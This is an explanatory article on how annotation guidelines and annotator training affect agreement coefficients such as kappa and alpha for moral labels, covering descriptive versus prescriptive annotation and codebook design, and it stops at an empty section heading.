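# How annotation guidelines and annotator training produce agreement on moral labels

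## Moral labels, agreement coefficients and validity

A moral label is a category assigned to a text, an image or an action to record what moral value it expresses or how it should be judged morally. Researchers collect these labels to study moral language and to train software that detects it or makes moral judgments itself. The people or models that assign the labels are called annotators, and human annotators usually get some training first. When researchers publish a dataset, they tend to defend it with an agreement coefficient, most often kappa, which equals 1 when annotators agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

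When trained annotators label a moral dataset with a kappa of 0.8, their agreement is decent evidence that they used the categories in the same way. It is much weaker evidence that the categories, as they used them, match the moral values they are named after.

### Two kinds of moral label

Some labels record what a text expresses. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology, and the largest group, 24 papers, tried to predict moral values from text. Of the 92, 49 built on Moral Foundations Theory, a theory in social psychology that traces people's moral reasoning, and its variation, to a set of innate foundations. In 2020 Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, published 35,108 tweets labeled with the theory's five pairs, each made of a virtue and a vice:

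- Care/harm: caring for others, and not harming them.
- Fairness/cheating: fairness and equality, and not cheating or exploiting people.
- Loyalty/betrayal: putting one's own group first, and not betraying or abandoning it.
- Authority/subversion: submitting to authority and tradition, and not undermining them.
- Purity/degradation: keeping sacred things, such as the body or a relic, pure, and not contaminating them.

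Annotators marked the two halves of each pair, such as care and harm, separately, because a tweet can complain of harm without saying anything about care. They should label the invented post "The landlord kept every deposit and laughed about it" as cheating even if they think the landlord was within his rights, because the label describes the writer's complaint, whether or not it is justified.

Other labels record whether something is wrong or breaks a norm. Given the action "reading your partner's messages while they sleep", an annotator might choose "wrong" over "acceptable". The phrase expresses no moral value, so the annotator has to rely on their own verdict or their idea of what most people would say. Delphi, a system from 2021, produces such verdicts. Critics objected that its builders had set out to describe people's morals but ended up with a model that outputs moral judgments, and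 Vida and colleagues found the same shift from description to judgment in several other projects. They also point out that Moral Foundations Theory is not an ethical theory. It offers no grounds for calling an action right, so a "fairness" label does not indicate approval.

This distinction matters when interpreting kappa because both kinds of disagreement lower it by the same amount. Two annotators who disagree about the landlord have probably read the post differently, while two who disagree about the messages may have read the phrase the same way but hold different moral views.

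### How a labeling project runs

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They describe four stages that recur across disciplines: designing the task, managing annotators and collecting labels, assessing quality, and either improving the labels or settling on a final set.

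Design includes writing the codebook, the guidelines that define the categories and how annotators should decide cases, and choosing the unit to label. One interviewee's team was labeling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. They switched from labeling sentences to labeling longer passages because they expected agreement to rise. As a result, a stereotype repeated five times in a passage counted only once, although repetition is part of what sways a listener.

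Training often includes a calibration round, in which annotators practice by labeling the same items, comparing answers and settling how such items should be labeled. Before their work counts, annotators may also have to pass a qualification test, usually scored against answers the researchers chose. The test can use gold items, whose answers are fixed in advance. Researchers can also mix gold items into the ordinary work to catch annotators whose labeling has drifted or who have stopped reading. Two of the interviewees warned that gold items that do not represent the concept will miss the same problems every time.

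The tweet corpus had 13 annotators, all undergraduate research assistants, who went through repeated training sessions. Early on, they discussed disagreements and sometimes changed labels. At least three of them labeled each tweet. The researchers decided the final label by majority vote but counted 50 percent as a majority, so two annotators out of four were enough to label a tweet as purity.

For agreement to be evidence about the procedure, annotators have to follow written guidelines and work separately, so that their agreement comes from the guidelines and not from discussing particular cases (Artstein, 2017, *Inter-annotator Agreement*). The published kappa should therefore exclude labels settled by discussion in a calibration round. In the standard procedure Artstein describes, a team writes guidelines, tests agreement, then revises the guidelines and tests again until agreement reaches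 the level it wants. When a team works this way, the published figure comes from the last test.

### Kappa and its relatives

Suppose two annotators read 200 posts and decide, for each, whether it expresses fairness.

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| A says no | 15 | 140 | 155 |
| Total | 45 | 155 | 200 |

They agree on 170 posts, so observed agreement is 170/200 = 0.85. Some of that would have happened anyway. Each annotator says yes to 45 posts in 200, a rate of 0.225, and no to the remaining 0.775. If they handed out their answers at those rates without looking at the posts, they would both say yes 0.225 × 0.225 = 0.051 of the time and both say no 0.775 × 0.775 = 0.601 of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.651 before rounding. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators in fact reached:

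kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.85 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.651), or about 0.57.

The drop from 0.85 to 0.57 looks reasonable given the yes answers alone. B marked only 30 of the 45 posts that A marked as fairness. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey by Artstein and Poesio, shows that when one category is rare and disagreements are few, kappa comes close to this proportion, the chance that a second annotator confirms a rare label given by the first. This proportion matters much more to users of the fairness labels than agreement on the 140 easy noes.

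Cohen's formula covers two annotators. Fleiss' kappa handles more by counting the pairs that agree. If two of three annotators say yes to a post, one of the three pairs agrees, and the post scores 0.33. Observed agreement is the average of these scores over all posts. For chance agreement, Fleiss pools everyone's answers into one overall rate per category, squares each rate and adds the squares. Cohen keeps a separate rate for each annotator. In the table, A and B say yes equally often, so the two methods give the same result. Artstein and Poesio argue that the pooled version is generally a better measure of reliability, because reliability is a property of the procedure and should not depend on who carried it out. Papers often report "kappa" without specifying which kind.

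Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha takes into account the distance between labels. If annotators rate wrongness from 1 to 5, the researcher can use the squared difference, so that a 1 and a 2 count as a disagreement of 1, while a 1 and a 5 count as a disagreement of 16. Fleiss' kappa would treat both disagreements the same. Alpha can also be calculated when some annotators haven't labeled every item. When all the labels are equally far apart, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small-sample correction. On the 200 posts, alpha is 0.571 and kappa is 0.570.

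Moral labels cause a particular difficulty because most of them are rare. By majority vote, only about 2 percent of the tweets about All Lives Matter in the corpus of Hoover and colleagues expressed degradation. When nearly every answer is no, chance agreement is very high and kappa can be low even though annotators seldom differ. The prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, removes this effect. The method, as set out in *Single leg mini squat*, a study of how consistently testers scored children's movements, is to replace the two agreement cells of the table with their average, do the same with the two disagreement cells, and compute kappa on the result. With 85, 85, 15 and 15 in the cells, chance agreement becomes 0.5 and the fairness example rises from 0.57 to 0.70. For two annotators and two categories it always works out as

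PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

As the formula shows, PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale, so it does not account for how often annotators use the label. If two annotators each marked a random 2 percent of tweets as degradation without reading them, they would agree on about 96 percent of tweets. Their kappa would be about zero and their PABAK 0.92. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, a study of how consistently people rate street scenes, recommends reporting PABAK in addition to kappa, which seems right. Hoover and colleagues reported both. Their Fleiss' kappas were relatively low, but they judged agreement reasonably high after the adjustment. The unadjusted figure deserves more weight in judging whether the annotators could tell degradation from its absence.

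The choice of coefficient therefore matters. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, computed 20 coefficients on each of four datasets and got very different values for the same dataset.

Pooling different kinds of items can also make a coefficient misleading. Artstein imagines two annotators sorting 100 questions and 100 statements into requests for information, offers and assertions. Their coefficient is 0.058 on the questions alone and 0.187 on the statements alone, but 0.698 on all 200 items together. The annotators can tell a question from a statement but can barely recognize an offer, which was the category of interest. A single figure for a moral dataset that mixes several topics, or one averaged over ten categories, could hide similarly low agreement on individual topics or categories.

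### Where the thresholds come from

The most familiar verbal scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They call values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and introduced them to describe one example, in which a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans had classified the same patients by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was.

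The 0.8 threshold comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences. Klaus Krippendorff proposed it in 1980 and allowed "tentative conclusions" between 0.67 and 0.8. Jean Carletta brought the convention into computational linguistics in 1996, and researchers there have aimed for 0.8 since. By 2004 Krippendorff was calling even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". *Interrater reliability* (McHugh, 2012), written for health researchers, treats anything under 0.60 as inadequate.

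So the 0.57 from the 200 posts is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale, weak on McHugh's, and too low for even a tentative conclusion by Krippendorff's rule. It is also an estimate, and the standard error formula McHugh gives puts its 95 percent confidence interval at roughly 0.43 to 0.71, which overlaps two of Landis and Koch's bands. McHugh defends the stricter cutoff on the grounds that health workers might change their practice on faulty evidence, and that a laboratory with 40 percent of its evaluations wrong would have an extremely serious problem. Because this argument depends on the consequences of error in health care, it does not settle how high kappa should be for moral labels.

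### Construct, reliability and validity

The construct is the concept a label is meant to capture, such as concern for fairness, as distinct from the procedure used to record it. Harvey and colleagues treat annotation as measurement in the social science sense. A team explicitly defines its concept, builds an instrument to measure it, applies the instrument, and examines the results. In a labeling project, the instrument is the codebook together with the annotators trained to use it.

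Reliability is the degree to which labeling the same items again, with other annotators or at another time, gives the same labels. Kappa and alpha are normally used to measure only agreement between annotators. Researchers rarely measure whether the same annotator would give the same labels later. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported this kind of consistency.

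Validity is the degree to which labels capture the construct they are said to capture. A measure can be reliable without being valid, which Artstein and Poesio illustrate with witnesses who share a prejudice. Suppose two people who assume that young men drive too fast see a collision involving a young male driver. When questioned separately, and again a month later, both say he was speeding. Their testimony is consistent, but the car's data recorder shows that he was under the limit.

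Artstein calls reliability necessary for correct labels but not sufficient. If two annotators contradict each other, at least one of them is mistaken, and nobody can rely on the pair. Where a project asks annotators for their own moral judgments and treats differences as data, reliability may not even be necessary. McHugh mistakenly infers correctness from agreement by reading percent agreement directly as the percentage of the data that is correct, which ignores every case where both annotators are wrong. Harvey and colleagues note that annotators can agree while misunderstanding the concept in the same way, sharing a bad assumption, or resolving a vague instruction alike. Some of their agreement may also come from a rule in the codebook rather than from the construct.

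A post about a landlord has no equivalent of the collision's data recorder to check labels against. Gold items do not provide one, because a gold answer is usually an expert's label. An annotator who matches the gold items has agreed with one more person, perhaps a better informed one, whose labels also need an argument for their validity.

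## Choosing between annotators' own judgments and a written rule

Gold items only make sense if each item has one right answer. They don't help researchers who want to know what people think of a post, because nobody can decide in advance what an annotator's opinion should be. Researchers therefore have to decide early whether annotators should report their own judgment or apply somebody else's. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named these two options in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (NLP is natural language processing).

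In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own view, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, they set their own view aside and apply one belief stated in the codebook. The names come from linguistics and ethics. A descriptive linguist studies how people use a language, while a prescriptive grammar sets rules for how they should use it. A prescribed rule need not be a good one, and a team could train annotators to apply a platform policy it thinks is wrong.

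Suppose 12 of 20 annotators call a post hateful. In a descriptive project, this means that about 60 percent of these people find the post hateful, give or take a few who misread it. In a prescriptive project, the disagreement is a fault, and the team has to find out whether some annotators misapplied the codebook or the codebook doesn't cover the post. Röttger and colleagues consider kappa a useful if noisy measure of quality in prescriptive work, but they argue that in descriptive work it can at best show how subjective the task is.

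Researchers can use descriptive labels to study who holds which view, or to estimate how acceptable users would find a system's decisions. Engineers who want a model to apply one rule consistently can train it on prescriptive labels.

Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they object to leaving the choice unstated, which they call an "undesirable middle ground". They went through 11 English-language datasets on hate speech and other abuse and could not clearly place two of them. One of the two gave annotators 11 detailed criteria, including whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, but left them to decide what was problematic. If two annotators label such a post differently, nobody can tell whether they hold different views or read the criterion differently. Because the annotators were partly following the rule and partly following their own opinions,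 the labels are a poor record of either.

### The experiment with 60 annotators

To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or non-hateful.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
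|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The first two groups answered different questions, and only one of them had long guidelines. Without a third group, the rise in kappa from 0.20 to 0.78 might have come from the question alone, if people agree more when they think about criteria instead of their feelings. The third group, a control, answered the prescriptive question with only a brief definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members. Its kappa was no better than the descriptive group's, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues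 conclude that annotators with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views.

So the detailed guidelines made most of the difference, and probably all of it. The control does not fully isolate their effect, because the prompts in the paper's appendix show that only the prescriptive group read a sentence asking for objective judgments and telling annotators to disregard their feelings. That sentence probably did not raise kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 by itself, but the design does not rule it out.

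The low figures are partly by design. Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which the annotators of an older corpus had split two to one, and they put ten men and ten women in each group to encourage disagreement. The 0.20 therefore does not estimate how far people disagree about hate speech in general. The 0.78 is more impressive because the guidelines produced agreement on posts that had divided earlier annotators.

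The agreement of 0.78 shows that people can apply this codebook consistently, but the experiment does not test whether the resulting labels are better labels of hate speech. Röttger and colleagues did not compare the labels with an independent standard, and they claim only that guidelines can get annotators to apply a specified belief. Twenty people with an equally detailed rule that exempted jokes would presumably have agreed about as well, and they would have labeled some of the posts the other way.

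Hate speech is also only one norm-laden category, and other moral labels may behave differently. *That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025) provides closer evidence from YouTube comments about six celebrities after public controversies. Its 57 annotators, a mix of students, activists and researchers, judged whether the writer of each comment they read meant to attack the celebrity, defend them or neither, and rated how unacceptable the comment was from 1 to 4. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.501 for the writer's intent and 0.222 for unacceptability. The two scales differ, so the gap is not exact, but it fits the distinction between labels for what a text expresses and labels for whether something is wrong. Annotators disagree more about whether something is wrong, so a written rule has more disagreement to remove there, and the choice to write one matters more.

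### The case for a written rule

Prescriptive labels are the obvious choice for a company that moderates content. It already has a policy and needs a model that applies it, so an annotator's own opinion of a post is irrelevant. Such policies can be very detailed. The guidelines a whistleblower shared from Facebook in 2021 were 300 pages long.

Disagreement also helps the team, because each disputed post points to a careless annotator or a gap in the codebook. But the best argument for a written rule is that other people can see it. Someone who thinks the policy is unjust can quote the clause they object to and argue against it, which they can't do when labels come from annotators' unstated opinions.

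This argument holds only if the team publishes its rule, and most teams seem not to. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers released guidelines for 34.1 percent of tasks and reported on annotator training for 18.7 percent. For many published datasets, readers therefore cannot check whether annotators used their own judgment or followed a written rule.

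The research team usually chooses the rule for a moral dataset, and hiring more annotators does not widen the range of views, because they all apply that rule. If 200 annotators follow a codebook written by three people, their labels may reflect the moral outlook of those three. Röttger and colleagues warn that a codebook can shut out minority beliefs if marginalized people have no part in writing it. They add that no codebook covers every case, so annotators always have to use some personal judgment.

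Annotators may also drift away from the rule without anyone noticing. In *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024), two pairs of annotators judged whether 200 sentences from news articles were subjective or objective, using 12 written criteria. One pair assigned labels in the ordinary way, and reported relying more on their own criteria and opening the guidelines mainly for hard sentences. The other pair recorded only which criteria applied to each sentence, and the researchers derived the label from those. This second pair disagreed about the criteria in 115 cases. In 66 of these the derived labels still matched, and in 58 of those 66 the two annotators had no criterion in common. An ordinary kappa would count all 66 as agreement. The study is small and did not involve moral labels, but a moral codebook in which different criteria can lead to the same label has the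 same weakness. Recording the criteria reveals these disagreements but takes longer, about 150 minutes per 100 sentences instead of 60.

### The case for annotators' own judgments

If researchers want to know what people think is wrong, people's own judgments are the data, and a codebook that told annotators what to think would ruin that data. Even when annotators label what a text expresses, more than one reading can be sensible. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an argument that a multi-party political system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator linked it to universalism, the concern for everyone's welfare, and another to achievement and personal security. Both readings are defensible, and a single final label would discard one.

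Small panels often miss minority views. Suppose 30 percent of people think an act is wrong, and a project asks three people at random. All three will find it acceptable in 34 percent of cases, and at least two will in 78 percent. The published majority label then does not show that almost a third of people object. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of posts labeled hateful, offensive or normal, and finds that 42.6 percent of all disagreement is between hateful and offensive. Where readers draw that boundary depends on how much harm they think it takes to call something hate, and majority vote discards the judgments of those who are outnumbered.

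A real survey needs far more people than most datasets have. Röttger and colleagues speak of dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, recruited from the population the data should represent. One project they cite collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 posts. Recent estimates of how many annotators are needed depend on the purpose. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that 20 per item are enough to estimate how polarized the answers are and which groups account for it, and that adding more helps little. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines what reliable statistical tests require. Once its analysis accounted for each person's habits across items, the best number of annotators per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

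If 30 percent of a population would call an act wrong, a random sample of 20 people estimates that share with a 95 percent margin of sampling error of about 20 percentage points either way, and a sample of 100 has a margin of about 9. Twenty people will therefore usually show that opinion is divided, but not whether the objectors are a fifth of the population or nearly half. These margins assume random sampling, and annotators who volunteer on a crowdsourcing site are a random sample only of the people who volunteer there.

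A descriptive project has no right answers to check labels against, so a mistake looks the same as a dissenting opinion. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. A descriptive project should therefore show some items to the same people twice, or it may report mistakes caused by tiredness as moral diversity.

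### Perspectivism and its critics

Much of the recent work on disagreement is called perspectivism. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes it as a movement to publish each annotator's labels separately and to test models against those labels instead of a single aggregated answer. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes weak perspectivists, who keep the separate labels, from strong ones, who also use the disagreement to train and evaluate models.

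Descriptive annotation asks annotators, before they label, to give their own views. Perspectivism overlaps with it but means keeping each annotator's labels separate, which anyone can decide to do after labeling, even if the annotators were following a rule. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) kept the separate labels for the moral foundations tweets of Hoover and colleagues. They gave a language model an added component that learns how each annotator tends to label. This raised the model's average F1 score for predicting individual labels from 62.6 to 72.8. F1 combines the share of a label's cases that a model finds with the share of its guesses that are right.

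Ren and colleagues take this as evidence of different moral perspectives. The result does show that the disagreement is not random, but these annotators had trained on the same categories, and someone who simply uses the purity label rarely is also predictable. A simpler version of the model, which learned only how readily each annotator uses each label, already reached 66.8, so part of the gain may reflect labeling habits that have little to do with moral views.

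Perspectivists also find it hard to give up the idea of a single correct answer. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped annotators by how often they agreed, to preserve their perspectives, but then scored the resulting models against majority-vote labels. Xu and Jurgens point out that whose perspectives to keep is a question about values that no modeling technique can answer. Researchers usually sort annotators by demographic group, and *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) criticizes the field for largely reducing disagreement to one demographic trait at a time. For moral labels, even several traits may not be enough. Lo and colleagues gave their annotators a standard questionnaire on moral foundations and found no significant relationship between the scores and gender, age or being a student, activist or researcher. Their sample was small and unbalanced,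 but the result suggests that balancing annotators by age and gender may not balance their moral views.

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, reject the premise that every annotator's view is equally valid. They argue that whether a post offends someone is personal, but whether it is sexist depends on whether it conveys a stereotype that exists in the culture. "Women need to be protected" conveys one even if the reader takes it as a compliment. In their view, an annotator who misses the stereotype has made a mistake, and a minority who know the prejudice from experience can be right when the majority is wrong. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend labeling hate and offense separately. But they don't think a codebook solves the problem, because they believe guidelines cannot make up for missing experience. They also concede that it may be impossible to fully carry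 out a scheme based on agreed social norms.

This is a good argument when the category refers to something in the text, such as a stereotype, and it extends fairly well to labels for the moral value a text expresses. It is weaker for verdicts on matters where a society has no settled norm, because treating dissent as a mistake there means that someone has already decided which view is correct.

### One post under both kinds of instruction

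Take an invented post: "Her own brother, and she called the police on him. I hope nobody in this town ever trusts Dana again."

Suppose first that the label should record the moral value a post expresses. A descriptive instruction might be "Which moral values, if any, do you see in this post?" Many people would answer "betrayal." Someone who thinks reporting a crime is a duty might see only spite, and someone else might add "harm" because the writer wants the town to turn on Dana. The researchers would keep all three answers.

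A prescriptive instruction might be "Mark betrayal when the writer condemns someone for acting against their family or group, whether or not you agree." Nearly all annotators would then mark betrayal in a post that condemns someone for lawfully reporting a relative to the authorities. If the team added an exception for lawful reports, nearly all would leave the post unmarked. Kappa could be equally high under both rules, so it doesn't help the team choose between them.

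Now suppose the label should record whether it was wrong to post this. Annotators asked for their own view would probably disagree, both because their moral views differ and because the post omits what the brother did. One annotator might picture an unpaid fine and another an assault. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* separates disagreement that better task design can resolve from disagreement that reflects real differences in how people evaluate things, and both are likely here. Adding a sentence about the brother's offense would remove the first kind and leave the second, which a survey of moral views is meant to measure.

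A platform might instead tell annotators to mark any post that names a private person and urges others to shun them, whatever that person did, so the brother's offense would no longer affect the label. Annotators might still disagree about whether "I hope nobody ever trusts Dana" urges anything, and the platform's policy staff would have to decide. Agreement would then rise, but nobody would have learned anything new about the ethics of public shaming.

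### Deciding by intended use

The first step is to decide what the labels will be used for. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, gives the example of a group studying hate against sexual minorities. If the group wants to build a moderation system, it should write precise rules that draw on local law and include reference examples for hard cases. If it wants to capture diverse opinions, it can ask "In your opinion, do you consider this text hateful towards sexual minorities?" and leave the definition broad. A project that needs both can ask two questions and store the answers separately.

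Descriptive labels are a bad basis for a system that issues verdicts. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Delphi, a system that judges everyday actions, learned from 1.7 million examples of people's judgments, compiled from five crowdsourced datasets. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that a description of people's morals should be expected to include conflicting judgments, but a standard for conduct cannot contain them. To turn such a collection into verdicts, someone has to decide which judgments to follow, and a survey gives no grounds for that decision.

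If the use calls for a prescriptive codebook, the next question is whether the rule is the target or stands in for something else. For the platform, the rule is the target. A label is correct if it follows the policy as its writers intended, and when annotators disagree about Dana, those writers can settle the matter. High agreement and a check by the policy staff are then nearly all the evidence needed to show that the labels are correct. The policy may still be unjust, but that would not make the labels incorrect.

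For a researcher who studies loyalty, the clause about families and groups is a proxy for a construct. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) defends prescriptive labels in management research because researchers there want to measure constructs with precise, unified definitions. That aim is reasonable, but the people who wrote the definition can be wrong about the construct, whereas policy writers cannot be wrong about what they meant. Part of the annotators' agreement comes from following the same codebook, and that part would remain even if the codebook misdefined the construct.

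One way to tell whether a written rule defines the correct label or only approximates a moral concept is to imagine an annotator who follows the codebook perfectly and produces a label that looks absurd. If the researchers would call the label correct and want to change the policy, the rule defines the label. If they would call the label wrong, the rule only approximates the concept, and they need separate evidence that the labels measure it.

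The right choice between annotators' own judgments and a written rule can change when someone reuses the data. For example, a platform's policy might permit any insult aimed at a politician. Its annotators would correctly leave all such posts unmarked, with excellent kappa. A political scientist who later used the same labels to measure online hostility would miss all of those insults.

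## Writing the codebook

A team that wants annotators to follow a written rule has to turn a word like "fairness" into instructions that they will all apply in the same way. A definition alone may not be enough. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators given a short definition of hate speech still reached a kappa of only 0.15. An earlier study that used the wording of a real policy had a similar result.

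### What a bare definition does

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues asked 56 people to judge 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis. Twenty-five participants, chosen at random, saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet. The other 31 saw no definition. Participants said whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated how offensive it was from 1 to 6.

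| | Definition shown | No definition |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Tweets people wanted to ban | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Average offensiveness | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Only the difference on banning was statistically significant. Krippendorff's alpha stayed between 0.18 and 0.29 for all three questions in both groups, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Ross and colleagues had reached an alpha of only 0.38 when they labeled their own collection of tweets, though they were already familiar with several published definitions.

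The definition lists what Twitter forbids, so it links hate speech to banning. Participants who saw it gave the same answer to whether a tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it in all but 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that these participants partly aligned their own opinion with the definition. But with a rule on the screen, some may have read the question about whether Twitter should ban a tweet as a question about whether the tweet broke the rule.

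Twitter's definition changed what follows from calling a tweet hateful, but people still used their own judgment of which tweets were hateful. It forbids people to "directly attack or threaten" others on grounds that include ethnicity and religion. Ross and colleagues mention the sentence "the refugees will live off our money", which generalizes and may be unfair. The definition gives readers no reason to change their minds about whether that sentence is an attack.

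For each tweet, Ross and colleagues also computed the share of each group that called it hate speech. These shares correlated at 0.895 between the two groups, even though alpha was only about 0.2, because averaging cancels out much of the disagreement between individuals. If any two people's answers correlate at r, the averages of two groups of n people correlate at about nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.2 and n = 28, that comes to 0.88. So the two groups ranked the tweets in nearly the same order, although individuals often disagreed. Ross and colleagues take the correlation to mean that both groups were judging the same construct. That seems plausible, but a shared sense of which tweets are rude would produce the same ranking.

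Longer instructions do not necessarily improve agreement. *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives*, which reports six studies of moral foundations in text, found that reliability hardly depended on how detailed the annotators' training was. Detail probably helps only when it settles cases that annotators would otherwise label differently.

### A post that needs a decision

Codebook writers have several devices for deciding such cases. An invented post will show how they work:

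"My sister trained all three new hires, and now all three earn more than she does. But sure, we're a family here."

Many readers would say this post is about fairness. Another might see only a complaint about money, or a jab at a company that likes to talk about loyalty.

Two published codebooks cover posts like this one. In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) labeled 16,123 Reddit comments with an updated version of the guide that Hoover and colleagues had used for tweets. The update splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit). In *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus*, Cao, Hu and colleagues (2024) labeled 25,671 posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and kept the original five pairs.

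### Visible cues

The quickest way to raise agreement is to replace a judgment with something annotators can see in the text. Trager and colleagues list typical words for each category, such as "equal" and "injustice" for equality, "deserve" and "favoritism" for proportionality, and "betray" and "family" for loyalty. If a codebook told annotators to mark a category whenever one of its words appeared, they would hardly ever disagree. But they would all mislabel the sister's post as loyalty, because it contains "family" and no fairness word.

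Trager and colleagues give annotators a word list but tell them that a listed word only "hints at the presence of a moral expression", and that a post can express a moral concern without any such word. They also cite a study that compared people's Facebook updates with their answers to a moral questionnaire. People who valued care, fairness or purity more used more of the matching words, but the study found no such link for authority or loyalty. Labels based strictly on a word list could therefore measure fairness tolerably well but be useless for loyalty, even with the same high kappa for both.

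Cao and colleagues use a milder version of this instruction. They tell annotators to "primarily focus on explicit signals of moral sentiment" and to guess at the writer's intent only when they can strongly defend the guess. Both codebooks illustrate the problem with the sentence "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible." A writer concerned with civil rights might mean that the state treats women unfairly, and a conservative Christian might mean that abortion violates something sacred. An annotator who picks one reading is labeling their own guess about the writer's politics, so the instruction is sensible here.

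Cao and colleagues justify a Chinese corpus of Weibo posts partly on the grounds that Chinese writers express moral feelings less directly than English ones, and that the platform's strict moderation encourages innuendo. But an instruction to favor explicit signals will tend to leave out this indirect language.

### Default answers for doubtful cases

A default is the answer annotators give when they cannot decide. *Morality Codebook*, a guide to labeling words in song lyrics, has several. A word that could fit most or all of the moral foundations gets a zero. When the context doesn't show whether "sick" or "wicked" is slang, annotators should "favor the explicit or standard meaning over the slang". This makes labels consistent, but the slang meaning may well be more likely in a pop song.

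For the sister's post, a default might be "If you are unsure whether the writer is making a moral complaint, leave the post unmarked." Annotators who couldn't decide whether she was complaining about fairness or only about money would then all leave it unmarked.

Defaults can have a large effect on kappa. In the earlier example of 200 posts, both annotators marked fairness in 30, split on another 30, and had a kappa of 0.57. Suppose the 30 posts they split on are exactly the ones they both find doubtful. Whether the codebook's default is to mark doubtful posts or leave them unmarked, the annotators will now agree on all 200 posts and kappa will be 1. But 15 percent of the posts are marked for fairness if doubtful posts are left unmarked, and 30 percent if they are marked. The annotators understand fairness no better than before, and any estimate from the data of how often people complain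 of unfairness will depend on which default the codebook uses.

Real annotators also disagree about which cases are doubtful, so the gain is smaller in practice. Trager and colleagues instead ask annotators to pick a label and then say whether they are very, somewhat or not confident in it. The codebook gives possible sarcasm as a reason to choose "somewhat". The sister's post would get a fairness label with a note of doubt. Recording doubt raises agreement less than a default does, but it lets later users decide how to handle doubtful posts.

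### Priority rules

When a post fits several categories, annotators may agree about what it contains and still choose different labels. A priority rule determines which label to use. Trager and colleagues have annotators look first for any of the six foundations. If they find none, they look for "thin morality", meaning a general verdict such as "John is a good man" that gives no moral reason. If they find neither, they label the comment non-moral.

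Annotators could not label a comment with both a foundation and thin morality. If the sister's post had ended with "It's just wrong," an annotator who had already marked proportionality could not also have recorded this general verdict. Thin morality is the most common moral label in the corpus, with 2,414 comments against 2,032 for care, the most common foundation. Those 2,414 are only the comments in which annotators found a general verdict but no foundation. The count therefore understates how often people on Reddit call things right or wrong, and the labels give no way to correct it.

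Priority rules can also require annotators to make judgments they are bad at. According to the codebook that Cao and colleagues print, annotators usually agreed on whether a text was moral but were less consistent about which moral domain was dominant, so it recommends marking each foundation as present or absent. But when Weibo posts received several labels, the team kept only the most significant ones. In the sister's post, the complaint about pay would probably take priority over the sarcasm about family. "Fairness" would be a defensible label, but the dataset would no longer show that the writer was also mocking an appeal to loyalty.

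### Exclusions

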